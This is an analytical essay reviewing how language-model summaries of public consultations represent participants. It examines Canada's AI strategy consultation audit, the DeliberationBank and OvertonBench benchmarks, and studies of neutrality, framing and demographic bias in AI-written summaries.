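*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, offers a rough estimate based on a keyword search. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. BetaKit counted words such as "ethical" and "privacy" as signs of concern about harm, so "Canada should lead the world in ethical AI" would count as a concern. Its figures therefore measure what people wrote about better than which side they were on. When BetaKit asked the minister's office how ISED had weighted the answers, a spokesperson pointed to the published report and data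 but didn't address the weighting.

In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost objects that ISED didn't disclose its prompts, its criteria for sorting answers or its review procedures. Attard-Frost also argues that the report creates a "false consensus" by listing conflicting recommendations, such as strong regulation and rapid growth, without showing how often people made each one.

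In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist makes a similar complaint about another part of the report, its summary of 32 papers by an expert task force. The experts disagreed about how quickly and broadly to regulate AI, but Geist found little sign of this in the government's summary. He compared it with summaries from ChatGPT and Perplexity, which he had asked to identify disagreements as well as themes, and that request probably explains some of the contrast.

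Scassa notes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that people also spin results without AI, and that these critiques were possible only because ISED disclosed its methods and published the material. But Scassa is also suspicious of the report's "general consensus" that trust depends on measures such as certification standards, audits and AI literacy programs. Scassa finds this consensus convenient because the government was probably already heading that way.

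More than 150 people and organizations signed an open letter objecting to the consultation's short deadline and the makeup of the task force. Scassa reports that the group behind the letter boycotted the consultation and set up its own.

### One score for each person

Mahajan studied the answers under two of the eight headings, education and skills ("Education") and safe AI and public trust ("Trust"). Each heading had three questions, and Mahajan combined each person's answers to them into one text. Software then removed texts under five words, near-duplicates, irrelevant answers and 154 French responses. Without the French responses, the audit can't show whether the summaries served French speakers as well as English speakers.

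ISED's summary of each topic has six sentences. If eᵢ is the embedding of person i's text and sⱼ that of sentence j, the person's coverage is:

c(i) = maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

Taking the highest similarity means one good match is enough, which is sensible because nobody needs all six sentences to be about their concern. But this measure penalizes sentences that list several points. Suppose an embedding had one number for each of four concerns. A sentence that mentioned all four equally would have the embedding (1, 1, 1, 1), and a person who wrote only about privacy would have (0, 1, 0, 0). Their similarity would be 0.5, even though the summary includes the person's whole point. ISED's Trust summary has a sentence like this, which lists bias, privacy breaches, job losses and the environmental footprint of AI.

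Mahajan counts people as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. To see who they were, Mahajan used software to sort the texts into clusters with similar meanings, nine for Education and seven for Trust. GPT-4o-mini named each cluster after reading its ten most typical texts. These are the main results from April:

| | Education | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,496 | 2,757 |
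| Average coverage by the official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage by six random participants' texts | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| People counted as excluded | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| People counted as excluded in the worst-covered cluster | 78.6% | 88.1% |

The worst-covered cluster for Education was critics of educational technology (173 people). For Trust, it was people who distrusted technology and its oversight (193 people).

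### Why the baseline changed the result

For the random baseline, Mahajan drew six participants, treated each one's full text as a sentence of a summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage. Mahajan repeated this 2,000 times, and coverage by the official summaries was 9.1% and 8.0% below the random average. Mahajan acknowledges that six random submissions wouldn't make a usable policy document, but argues that a good summary should at least beat them.

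The comparison was unfair to the official summaries, whose sentences average only 15 to 17 words. A participant's text could contain full answers to three questions. If each participant wrote 100 words, six participants would have about six times as much space as the ministry's summary. Participants' texts also resemble one another in form, because they answer the same questions in the same order, often in the first person. This puts a summary sentence that begins "Respondents called for" at a disadvantage, whatever its content.

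The gap was also less certain than it looked. Each official summary scored about two standard deviations below the average random draw. If the draws followed a bell curve, about 2% of them would score lower, so the reported probability of less than 0.1% seems too small. Another of Mahajan's measures, the Wasserstein distance, is based on the least movement needed to turn the whole spread of participants' embeddings into that of the summary's sentences. By that measure, the Trust summary was only 0.8 standard deviations worse than the average draw, a difference that chance could easily produce.

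In the later version, Mahajan compared the summaries with random text of exactly equal length. The summaries now had higher average coverage, but whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The result probably reversed because the earlier random text had been longer than the summaries. The later version also describes the data as 5,253 records from 2,861 people. The April version had reported 5,253 respondents because it counted twice the 2,392 people who answered under both headings.

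The new result shows that the summaries are no worse than chance, but it is weak evidence that they are representative. Four language models and a team of reviewers should beat random text by a margin that doesn't depend on the choice of embedding model.

### A cutoff that moves with the scores

The overall exclusion rates are almost useless for judging the summaries. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values are more than one standard deviation below the average. Mahajan's 16.9% and 15.3% are close to that figure, so even an excellent summary could produce similar rates.

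The street example shows how such a cutoff can mislead. Suppose a summary's coverage is 0.4 for the 15 residents who want a trial and 0.6 for everyone else. The average is 0.57 and the cutoff is 0.50, so the 15 count as excluded. If the town then rewrites the summary and raises everyone's coverage by 0.2, the cutoff rises to 0.70. The same 15 still count as excluded, although their coverage is now 0.6, which was enough for everyone else under the first summary.

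Now suppose the summary gives the 60 supporters a coverage of 0.4 and the other 40 residents 0.6. The average falls to 0.48 and the cutoff to 0.38, so nobody counts as excluded, even though the summary covers most of the town poorly. When there are only two levels of coverage, the poorly covered group falls below this cutoff only if it is a minority.

Mahajan has also released software, the Co-creation Provenance Lab, that lets officials revise a summary and watch how the exclusion rate changes. A revision that helped everyone equally would leave the rate unchanged. Officials could avoid this problem by applying the first draft's cutoff to all later drafts.

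Mahajan also tried other cutoffs. For Education, the share of people excluded ranged from 31.8% at half a standard deviation below the average to 1.6% at two standard deviations. The ranking of clusters by coverage stayed the same, so the audit is more useful for comparing clusters than for counting excluded people.

### Thirty phrases against 2,272

The April audit also used software to extract key phrases, and found 2,272 different phrases in the Education responses and 30 in the official summary. About 77% of the summary's phrases also appeared in the responses, but only 13% of the responses' phrases appeared in the summary. The figures for Trust were 83% and 18%. Mahajan calls this pattern "inconsistent with good-faith compression" and argues that a fair summary would have roughly equal percentages.

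That can't be right for a summary this short. If ISED had copied 30 phrases from the responses, 100% of its phrases would have come from participants. But if each matched one participant phrase, they would cover only 1.3% of the 2,272. The reported 13% is ten times higher, so the software must have matched many participants' phrases to the same phrase in the summary. The percentage is low mainly because the summary is so much shorter than the responses. The percentage also gives a phrase that one person used the same weight as one that hundreds used.

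The high percentage is more informative, since it suggests that most of the summary's vocabulary came from the public. It doesn't show that the summary reported people's positions correctly, because supporters and opponents can both use a phrase like "AI in schools".

Mahajan tried to use GPT-4o-mini to check whether the summaries kept the positions in the responses. For Education, the model rated four of the six sentences as softer or more abstract than the responses closest to them. It rated another as a reversal, because the summary favors critical thinking over "narrow technical training", while people in the closest responses wanted the humanities to replace training focused on AI. That looks more like softening than reversal. For Trust, the ratings varied so much between runs that Mahajan left them out of the main analysis.

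### Critics and skeptics

Mahajan concludes that exclusion was concentrated among dissenters, with rates of 33% to 88% in the clusters that expressed dissent, but some clusters don't fit this pattern. In one labeled as skepticism towards AI, only 0.7% of people counted as excluded. In another, labeled as building trust through transparency and regulation, 50.2% did, although ISED's Trust summary opens with transparency and goes on to recommend audits and disclosure. Many people in the second cluster may have written only a few words, or the label may fit its ten most typical texts better than the rest.

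Some clusters were also likely to score badly. Education had nine clusters but only six sentences, so at least three clusters couldn't have a sentence of their own. Mahajan formed the clusters from the same embeddings that produced the coverage scores, so large differences in coverage between clusters are unsurprising. The audit's contribution is to identify which clusters were left out.

A reader can check the result for critics of educational technology without embeddings. According to Mahajan, these critics worried about the exploitation of data, corporate control of educational technology and the loss of traditional teaching. None of these worries appears in ISED's six sentences on education, where the concerns listed are job displacement, environmental harm and "cognitive dependency".

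People who distrusted oversight are a similar case. The Trust summary reports strong skepticism about generative AI, but it portrays the skeptics as demanding strict regulation and describes oversight bodies as essential. Neither statement represents someone who doubts that any regulator would do the job properly.

The sizes of the clusters support the complaint about false consensus, perhaps more strongly than the coverage scores do. Clusters labeled as skepticism, opposition or critique contained 864 people (35%) in Education, and those labeled as rejection, skepticism or distrust contained 929 (34%) in Trust. Yet the Education summary begins with the claim that respondents "had a clear view" that Canada needs digital literacy for everyone and advanced AI skills for specialists. The numbers are rough because they rely on GPT-4o-mini's labels, but a third of respondents is too large a share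 to leave out when describing their overall view.

Style accounts for some of the differences in coverage. The shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower than comparable longer ones, and assertive responses scored slightly higher than others. The critics of educational technology scored 0.19 below the Education average, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain their low score. Mahajan also found that people whose texts were unusual for their own cluster had lower coverage. This is partly a result of how coverage is measured, since a text that is far from most others will usually be far from a summary of them.

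Of the people who answered under both headings, 154 counted as excluded both times, nearly three times the 54 expected by chance. Mahajan takes this as a sign that some people's way of writing makes them "structurally invisible". But consistent opinions could produce the same overlap, since a person who opposes AI in schools probably also distrusts the companies that make it.

Results for clusters are more dependable than results for individuals. When Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other embedding models, the same clusters were at a disadvantage. The models agreed 86% to 91% of the time on whether a given person was excluded, but they would agree about 73% of the time even if each picked 16% of people at random. The Co-creation Provenance Lab can create pages where participants check whether a summary represented them. At these rates of agreement, roughly one in ten would get a different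 answer from a different embedding model.

Mahajan acknowledges that coverage can't distinguish exclusion from fair generalization. If someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions "job displacement", the similarity may be only moderate even though the summary includes the point. Low coverage is therefore a reason to read a response, not proof that the summary ignored it.

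The audit also can't establish that language models caused the gaps. It compares people's responses with a published text that models and officials produced together, and there is no summary by human analysts for comparison. Mahajan blames language models' tendency to favor views compatible with consensus, but an official who wanted a short, agreeable paragraph could have made the same omissions.

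### What better coverage looked like

In the later version, Mahajan compared ISED's summaries with extracts from the responses, keeping the extracts no longer than the summaries. The extracts gave better coverage, both on average and for the worst-covered people. Mahajan chose the extracts using one set of people's responses and tested them on another, so they weren't picked to suit the people being scored. This makes the comparison much stronger than a similar one in the April version, which didn't match the lengths or separate the two sets of people.

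The extracts still had an advantage because they were in participants' own language, which probably brings their embeddings closer to those of other participants' texts. The method was also designed for good coverage, while ISED was writing a readable account for policymakers. A higher-scoring set of quotations could be harder to follow than ISED's text, and would be no better at showing how many people agreed with each point.

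Even so, the comparison shows that length alone does not explain the low coverage. A ministry could check its draft against the extracts without publishing them. If the software picked a quotation about companies collecting pupils' data and the draft didn't mention this, an official could search the responses for that complaint, count the people who made it, and add a sentence with the number.

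## Human ratings and judges trained on them

Mahajan's audit used embeddings to estimate how well Canada's summaries covered each participant, without asking participants whether they recognized their own views in the text. Asking them is the most direct test of representativeness, and people notice problems that a similarity score doesn't measure, such as a summary that mentions their complaint but makes it sound petty. But collecting ratings is slow and expensive, so researchers have also trained software on them to predict how people would rate a summary.

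### Six raters for each summary

DeliberationBank combines contributions from 7,500 people in the US, according to the project page of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*. The researchers, from the University of Toronto, KAUST, MIT and Stanford, built it in three stages:

1. For each of ten questions, 300 people wrote an opinion, making 3,000 in total. Five questions were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. The other five had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees.
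2. Five models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-32B) summarized batches of these opinions. The researchers varied the size of the batches and ran each model three times per batch size, which produced 750 summaries.
3. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question. They then rated the summary from 1 to 5 and compared it with a second summary on the same question.

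Each person rated the summary on four measures: how far it reflected their own perspective (representativeness), how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it (policy approval). Writing their own opinion first makes raters commit to a view before the summary can influence them.

However, the 4,500 raters were not among the 3,000 people whose opinions the models summarized, so nobody rated a summary of their own opinion. Suppose someone outside the 100 residents in the street example thinks delivery vans should keep access, and gives the town's summary a low rating because it doesn't mention this. If none of the 100 mentioned vans, the summary is faithful but still gets a low rating. The ratings therefore depend both on how well a summary reflects its source opinions and on how well those opinions represent the public. This matters most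 for small batches. If 10% of people hold a view, a random batch of ten opinions leaves it out 35% of the time.

### Training the judge

The researchers trained DeliberationJudge on 3,600 of the 4,500 annotations and tested it on the other 900. The judge is a version of DeBERTa, a small language model that analyzes text but doesn't generate it. It takes the question, one person's opinion and a summary as input and returns four scores between 0 and 1, one for each quality. Like the reward model in the Habermas Machine, it predicts one person's reaction to one text.

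The training data combine ratings from 1 to 5 with comparisons, which the researchers spread over a wider scale from −1 to 7. They then converted every value r on that scale to a target y between 0 and 1:

y = (r + 1) / 8

Training reduces the squared difference between the judge's prediction ŷ and the target, averaged over the four qualities d:

loss = (1/4) Σ_d ½(ŷ_d − y_d)²

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* describes this as a Huber loss, which is meant to limit the influence of extreme ratings. But the limit applies only to errors larger than 1, and two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so extreme ratings keep their full influence.

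The conversion also makes the judge's scores easy to misread, because it maps ratings of 1 to 5 onto a range of 0.25 to 0.75. A score of 0.62 is equivalent to about 4 out of 5, and a gap of 0.08 between two scores is about 0.6 of a rating point.

To evaluate a summary, the judge scores it against every opinion in the batch, and the software averages the results. The judge takes about 0.03 seconds per opinion, while most general-purpose models take more than eight seconds. For a consultation with 5,000 responses, scored one at a time, the judge would take about two and a half minutes and most general-purpose models would take more than 11 hours.

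### How closely the judge agrees with people

Overall, DeliberationJudge's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's, while the next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, managed about 0.20. The gap narrows when general-purpose models get some help. The researchers also gave GPT-5 five rated examples in its prompt, and tested DeliberationJudge on two new questions, about banning phones in schools and about flexible work. These are the rank correlations with human scores:

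| Quality | DeliberationJudge, original questions | GPT-5 with five examples, original questions | DeliberationJudge, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Informativeness | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Neutrality | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Policy approval | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The results for the original questions probably overstate the judge's ability. Each summary had six annotations, and the researchers split the annotations at random, so almost every summary in the test also appeared in the training data with ratings from other people. The judge could do fairly well by learning which summaries people liked, without learning to compare an opinion with a summary.

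The results on new questions are a better guide for a town, because it will almost always ask something the judge has never seen. These figures are imprecise, since only about 200 people rated summaries for this test, but they are all much lower than on the original questions. The larger general-purpose models reached 0.30 to 0.35 for representativeness on the original questions without any examples. They might do better than DeliberationJudge on a new question, but the study doesn't include that comparison. GPT-4.1, a larger model trained on the same ratings as DeliberationJudge, also did worse on new questions, falling from 0.29 to 0.16 for representativeness.

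The judge's quality also seems to depend on details of its training. A larger version of DeBERTa, trained on the same annotations, reached only 0.16 for representativeness on the original questions. The researchers conclude that the smaller version has the right capacity for the task. A drop that large could also mean training failed, or 3,600 annotations are too few for a dependable result.

The highest achievable correlation is hard to estimate. Only one person rated each pairing of an opinion with a summary, so the data can't show how closely two people with the same opinion would agree. If their ratings would often differ by a point or two, 0.48 may be near the limit. In earlier work cited in the paper, single ratings were good enough for training, but that doesn't help estimate the limit.

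A judge that is unreliable for individuals can still rank models correctly, because averaging cancels some of its errors. The researchers compared its ranking of the five models from the second stage with the human ranking. The correlation was 1.00 for informativeness, 0.90 for both neutrality and policy approval, and 0.60 for representativeness. With only five models, a random ranking would reach 0.60 or more about 17% of the time. The evidence that the judge ranks models correctly is therefore weakest for representativeness, the quality this benchmark was mainly built to measure.

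### Eighteen models with similar scores

The researchers then had 18 models summarize batches of 10 to 300 opinions, and DeliberationJudge scored the summaries. GPT-5 Mini came first with an average of 0.622 over the four qualities, followed by GPT-5 (0.617), Claude Sonnet 4 (0.615) and Claude Opus 4 (0.614). Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, came last with 0.550. The highest and lowest averages are equivalent to about 4.0 and 3.4 out of 5 on the raters' scale. Neutrality scores were even closer, with about 0.02 between the highest and the lowest.

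The published margins of error are 0.006 or less, but they don't include the judge's mistakes. If people's ratings typically differ from the average by one point, which is 0.125 on the judge's scale, a correlation of 0.48 would leave a typical error of about 0.11 for a single opinion. That is larger than the 0.072 gap between the first and last models. Averaging over hundreds of opinions removes the random part of that error, but not a consistent preference, such as for longer summaries or one company's style. GPT-5 Mini wrote none of the summaries that people rated, so its first place depends entirely on the judge.

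Larger models generally scored higher, so it looks odd that Qwen3-1.7B outscored the 4B, 8B and 30B models in its family. It seems safe to conclude that the leading models summarize better than the smallest one, but these scores aren't a good basis for a town to choose among the top four. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier.

The models may differ in quality by more than the narrow spread of their scores. Training a judge to minimize squared error pulls its uncertain predictions toward the average, which makes good and bad summaries look more alike than they are.

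### Why scores stop rising at about 100 opinions

Scores rose as the batches grew from 10 opinions to about 100, then stayed roughly level up to 300. The researchers take this as a sign that models can't make use of larger sets, but the larger sets may just contain little that is new. If 3% of people hold a view, a random sample of 100 opinions will include it 95% of the time, and the next 200 will mostly repeat the first 100.

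This wouldn't justify summarizing only 100 responses, because a random 100 would miss a view that 1% of people hold 37% of the time.

### Two ways to define a minority

To measure how well summaries represent minority opinions, the researchers collected about 1,000 new opinions on whether current US tariff policy would have a positive or negative effect, and about 1,000 more on how AI had changed people's lives. They defined minorities in two ways.

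In the first method, participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Those who answered "yes" counted as the minority, and those who answered "no" or "not sure" did not.

The second was to look for opinions whose embeddings were unusually far from others. For tariffs, the software first separated positive, negative and neutral opinions. For AI, it sorted the opinions into eight topics. Within each group it calculated a "local outlier factor", or LOF. In the formulas below, the neighbors of an opinion x are the 20 opinions closest to it, d(x, y) is the distance between two embeddings, and d₂₀(y) is the distance from y to its own 20th-nearest neighbor:

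density(x) = 1 / average over neighbors y of max{d(x, y), d₂₀(y)}

LOF(x) = average density of x's neighbors / density(x)

An opinion has an LOF of about 1 if it is about as far from its neighbors as they are from theirs. If it is typically 0.6 away from its neighbors, while they are typically 0.3 away from theirs, its LOF is 2. For tariffs, the researchers counted the 10% of people with the highest LOFs in each group as the minority, which came to 108 people.

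The software compares opinions only within a group, so it finds unusual reasons rather than unpopular positions. In the street example, it would select only the two or three of the 25 opponents with the least typical arguments, along with about six supporters. It would select 10% of the residents even if they all wrote nearly the same thing.

### The minority gap

The models summarized all the opinions on each question, and DeliberationJudge scored how well each opinion was represented. This is how far minority opinions fell behind the rest:

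| Opinions | Self-described minority | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Up to 0.08 | 0.03 |
| How AI changed lives | About 0.02 | 0.04 |
| All ten original questions | Not tested | 0.036 |

The largest gap, 0.08, is slightly more than the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models. The smallest gap is about a sixth of a rating point. On the ten original questions, the average gap for outliers was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, so switching models would barely have reduced it.

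As a control, the researchers picked random groups the same size as the outlier groups. The gap for those was only 0.001 to 0.002, so small groups don't score lower just because they are small. But the control can't rule out a problem with the judge, DeliberationJudge. It was trained on mostly typical opinions and may give an unusual one a low score even when the summary includes its point. The researchers could test this by adding an unusual opinion to a summary and checking whether its score rises. Because the gaps come from the judge's predictions, they could also ask the people who wrote the unusual opinions to rate the summaries.

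Some of the gap also reflects what a reader would want. One participant wrote about using AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary of 1,000 opinions can reasonably leave that out. A gap on a policy question like tariffs is more worrying. The prompt asked for "an overall summary of the comments" and didn't mention minority views, so the study measures what models do when they aren't asked to include them.

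### Two minorities that hardly overlap

The two methods picked mostly different people. Their overlap on the Jaccard index, where 1 means identical groups, was 0.09 for tariffs and 0.10 for AI. For tariffs, the published figures imply that about 110 people described themselves as a minority and that about 18 of them were also among the 108 outliers. Two unrelated groups of that size would share about 12 people by chance, so the two labels are only weakly related.

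The researchers' examples help explain this. One person who felt in the minority wasn't sure what tariffs would do and wanted more data, but many others said the same. One outlier argued that tariffs restart conversations about race and ethnicity, but didn't feel in the minority. The researchers suggest that summaries underrepresent the first kind of opinion because people express it less confidently, and the second because it is rare.

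In the street example, a supporter who believes that nobody else wants the closure would be a self-described minority, even though 59 other people support it. A caregiver with an unusual reason for opposing it could be an outlier. Neither method would reliably find the 15 people who want a trial, because neither counts how many people hold each position. A town that wants to protect minority opinions should decide which kind of minority it means before it chooses a test.

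### OvertonBench: counting viewpoints instead of averaging people

An average over individuals can look good even when the summary completely fails to represent one group. Suppose the 100 residents rate a summary, and the supporters give it 4.5 on average, the opponents 4.2, and the people who want a trial 2.0. The overall average is still 4.05.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting the viewpoints that a text represents. Its benchmark, OvertonBench, tests models' answers to questions, not summaries. The researchers recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person wrote short opinions on three of 60 questions and rated, from 1 to 5, how well eight models' answers represented their perspective, which produced 28,992 ratings in total. Fifteen questions were about US politics,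 and 45 were about values and everyday life, such as whether soulmates are real.

Participants also voted on at least ten of one another's opinions per question. Software based on the method used by Polis then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. This way, the participants' own judgments determine which opinions belong together, without relying on embeddings. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. If W(x) is the set of viewpoints on question x and M(x) is the set that model M's answer covers:

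coverage(M, x) = |W(x) ∩ M(x)| / |W(x)|

The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all questions. A second version weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it. With the ratings above, the street summary covers two of three viewpoints, so its coverage is 0.67, or 0.85 if weighted. Both figures are below 1 because the summary doesn't represent some people, which can't be seen from the average rating of 4.05.

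The paper defines a viewpoint as covered if most of its holders feel represented, but applies its cutoff to their average rating. If five people give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, three of the five feel fully represented, yet the average is 3.4 and the viewpoint counts as not covered.

### What the eight models scored

After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the models covered between about 35% and 41% of viewpoints. These are the scores of five of them:

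| Model | All questions | Political questions | Values and everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.398 | 0.268 | 0.443 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.396 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.446 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.368 |

The models' ranking depends heavily on the questions. DeepSeek V3 was the best model on values and the worst on politics, while o4-mini was the best on politics and the second worst on values. o4-mini ranked first overall in an earlier version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, which had 100 participants. In the full study, only Gemma's overall score differed significantly from the average.

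Taking the model answer that best covered each individual viewpoint would raise coverage to 0.69, so the models often missed different viewpoints. About 30% of viewpoints were missing from all eight answers.

Unweighted scores give very small groups a lot of influence. Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate their method with a question on carbon emissions that had groups of 49, 3 and 8 people, so the three people determined a third of the score. A more extreme example is a question about conversion therapy. The published scores imply that 61 people answered it and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer covered two viewpoints, held by 50 of those people in total. The other 11 viewpoints must have been held by one person each. Claude's coverage on that question was 0.15 unweighted and 0.82 weighted, so the low unweighted score doesn't show that its answer left out most of the debate.

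The weighted scores, between 0.43 and 0.53, are also low. Covering only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes it harder for the average to reach 4. A one-person group reaches 4 if that person chooses 4 or 5.

### The automated version

Repeating the survey for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings on the political questions. For each prediction, they gave it the participant's written opinion and the participant's ratings of the other seven answers to the question. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging those seven ratings.

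In a small pilot, Gemini's error was 0.59 points when given only the person's other ratings and 1.05 when given only their written opinion. A town normally has people's opinions but no ratings, so the error there would probably be closer to 1.05.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated rankings of models. However, the researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each comparison still came from people. A harder test is to compare all eight predicted scores with the human ones:

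| Model | People's ratings | Gemini's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.299 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 0.292 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.329 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.224 |

The rank correlation between these two columns is only 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude, which Gemini ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without Claude the correlation is 0.68, but someone testing a new model can't know in advance whether it is another exception.

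This makes the results for newer models hard to trust. On the political questions, Gemini's predictions gave Grok 4 a score of 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188, the lowest of all the models, so Gemini evidently didn't favor its own successor. But an error as large as the one for Claude could move any of these models most of the way up or down the table. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) also used the benchmark in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, and report that small models they had trained to give several perspectives did well on it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who present their results on the benchmark's website, still count only eight models there.

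### Answering a question is different from summarizing opinions

OvertonBench gives a model a question but no opinions to summarize. A low score means that the model didn't mention a view unprompted, perhaps because it gave a direct answer to a question like "Are there aliens?" A summarizer is given the opinions, so when it leaves one out, it omits something a person submitted. Scores of 0.35 to 0.41 therefore don't estimate how much a summary of a consultation would miss.

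Invented views are a problem for both tasks, but they are easier to catch in a summary. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that a diverse answer can still include views that the relevant population doesn't support. They argue that a coverage score needs a separate check that the views are valid, since a model could otherwise raise its score by listing more of them. That check is fairly simple in a consultation. If a summary mentions cyclists and none of the 100 residents did, it is wrong, even if cyclists would be sensible to mention.

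This matters even more when developers train models to maximize coverage. Fu and colleagues rewarded their models for matching a list of reference perspectives and for avoiding repetition. The trained models covered far more of the list, but nothing in the reward penalizes a distinct perspective that nobody holds. A model trained this way to summarize the street consultation could learn to add plausible objections about buses and deliveries because some might match the list.

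The rating method itself could work well for summaries. The town could send its draft to the 100 residents, ask each how well it reflects what they wrote, and look at the answers separately for supporters, opponents and people who want a trial. That would avoid the mismatch in DeliberationBank, because people would be rating a summary of their own opinions. With groups of 60, 25 and 15, no group's result would depend on a single rating. The town would still need to examine the lowest ratings, since some residents will object to a summary for reporting the other side fairly.

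## Neutrality and the survival of arguments

Residents who read the town's draft could call it biased for quite different reasons. DeliberationBank's raters gave each summary a single neutrality score, which can't separate these complaints. People use the word "neutral" for at least three properties, and each sentence below lacks only the one beside it:

| Property | Sentence that lacks it |
|---|---|
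| Unslanted wording | Supporters want relief from traffic noise, while opponents grumble that disabled residents need parking by the door. |
| Equal quality of treatment | Supporters want relief from traffic noise and room to sit outside in the evening, while opponents are concerned about access. |
| Faithful reporting of reasons | Supporters want relief from traffic noise, while opponents expect local shops to lose customers. |

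A search for loaded words would catch "grumble", which makes a serious objection sound petty, but it would miss the problems in the other two sentences. The sentence about access contains nothing false or rude, but it includes two concrete reasons from supporters and only a vague phrase for opponents. The sentence about shops is polite and balanced, but none of the 25 opponents mentioned shops.

### Calm wording can lose information

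Language models remove slant more often than they add it. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,331 summaries of US political news by the AI tools in three web browsers. The summaries toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it and added anger to only 2% of those that didn't. The difference was smaller for fear, which the summaries reduced in 21% of fearful articles and added to 12% of the others. Some of the reduction in anger may come from compression, since a short text has less room for it, and the audit had no human-written summaries for comparison.

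The tools made 41% of pro-Republican articles more neutral, but only 23% of anti-Republican ones. The figures for pro- and anti-Democratic articles were closer, at 35% and 33%. Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles may express these stances in different ways. For example, a summary can leave out praise for a politician, but a report of a scandal stays negative even in neutral language.

Training is one likely cause of neutral summaries. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) attributes this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people prefer. A model trained this way may replace "deeply concerning" with a flat statement of fact. In *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026), Kennedy, Parker and colleagues instructed nine models to write faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning news summaries, and found a general pull toward the center.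 *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), which tested older models, found that the most common change of framing in summaries of Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral.

A calmly worded summary can still lean politically. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models wrote "neutral" summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets. The better summaries were closer to left-leaning outlets' coverage of the same events than to right-leaning coverage. But the centrist reports may already have been closer to the left-leaning coverage, so the models didn't necessarily add the lean.

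In a consultation, the strength of feeling is part of the answer, although many news readers would welcome less anger. If "I am terrified that an ambulance won't reach my mother" is summarized as "one resident raised emergency access", the council doesn't learn about the resident's fear, which it needed to know. "One resident is terrified that an ambulance could not reach her mother" keeps the fear and remains neutral by attributing it to the resident.

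Some metrics would penalize that sentence. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang and colleagues score neutral tone as the share of sentences that are neither positive nor negative. They also measure whether the summary keeps the source's attitude toward the people and organizations it names, which is closer to what a town needs. None of the prompts or selection methods they tried fixed the summaries' problems on this second measure.

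### The same story with a different speaker

In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) studied wording and framing in much more personal texts. Three small open models summarized 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives. Three psychology researchers read eight of the interviews and judged the summaries. They repeatedly found that the models skipped or played down painful events. Summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death, and another summary mentioned a father's murder only in passing. The models could also add feelings that an interviewee had not expressed. When one Black interviewee described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, a summary turned this into "hatred for white people".

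Subbiah and colleagues also asked the models to list each speaker's core values, then repeated the request with one added sentence giving the speaker's race and gender. The interview was the same, so a consistent change in the list must have come from the added sentence. With that sentence, Llama 3.1 8B listed "hard work" more often for white men and less often for white women, and Llama 3.2 3B listed "perseverance" less often for Black women. All three models became less likely to list growth or self-awareness for Black men.

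Most of these shifts were small, and some are probably due to chance. Twenty values, four groups and three models make 240 comparisons, and about a dozen would be significant at the 5% level even if the label had no effect. The result for Black men is more convincing because it appeared in all three models. The interviews were too private to send to a company's servers, so the researchers didn't test any of the leading models.

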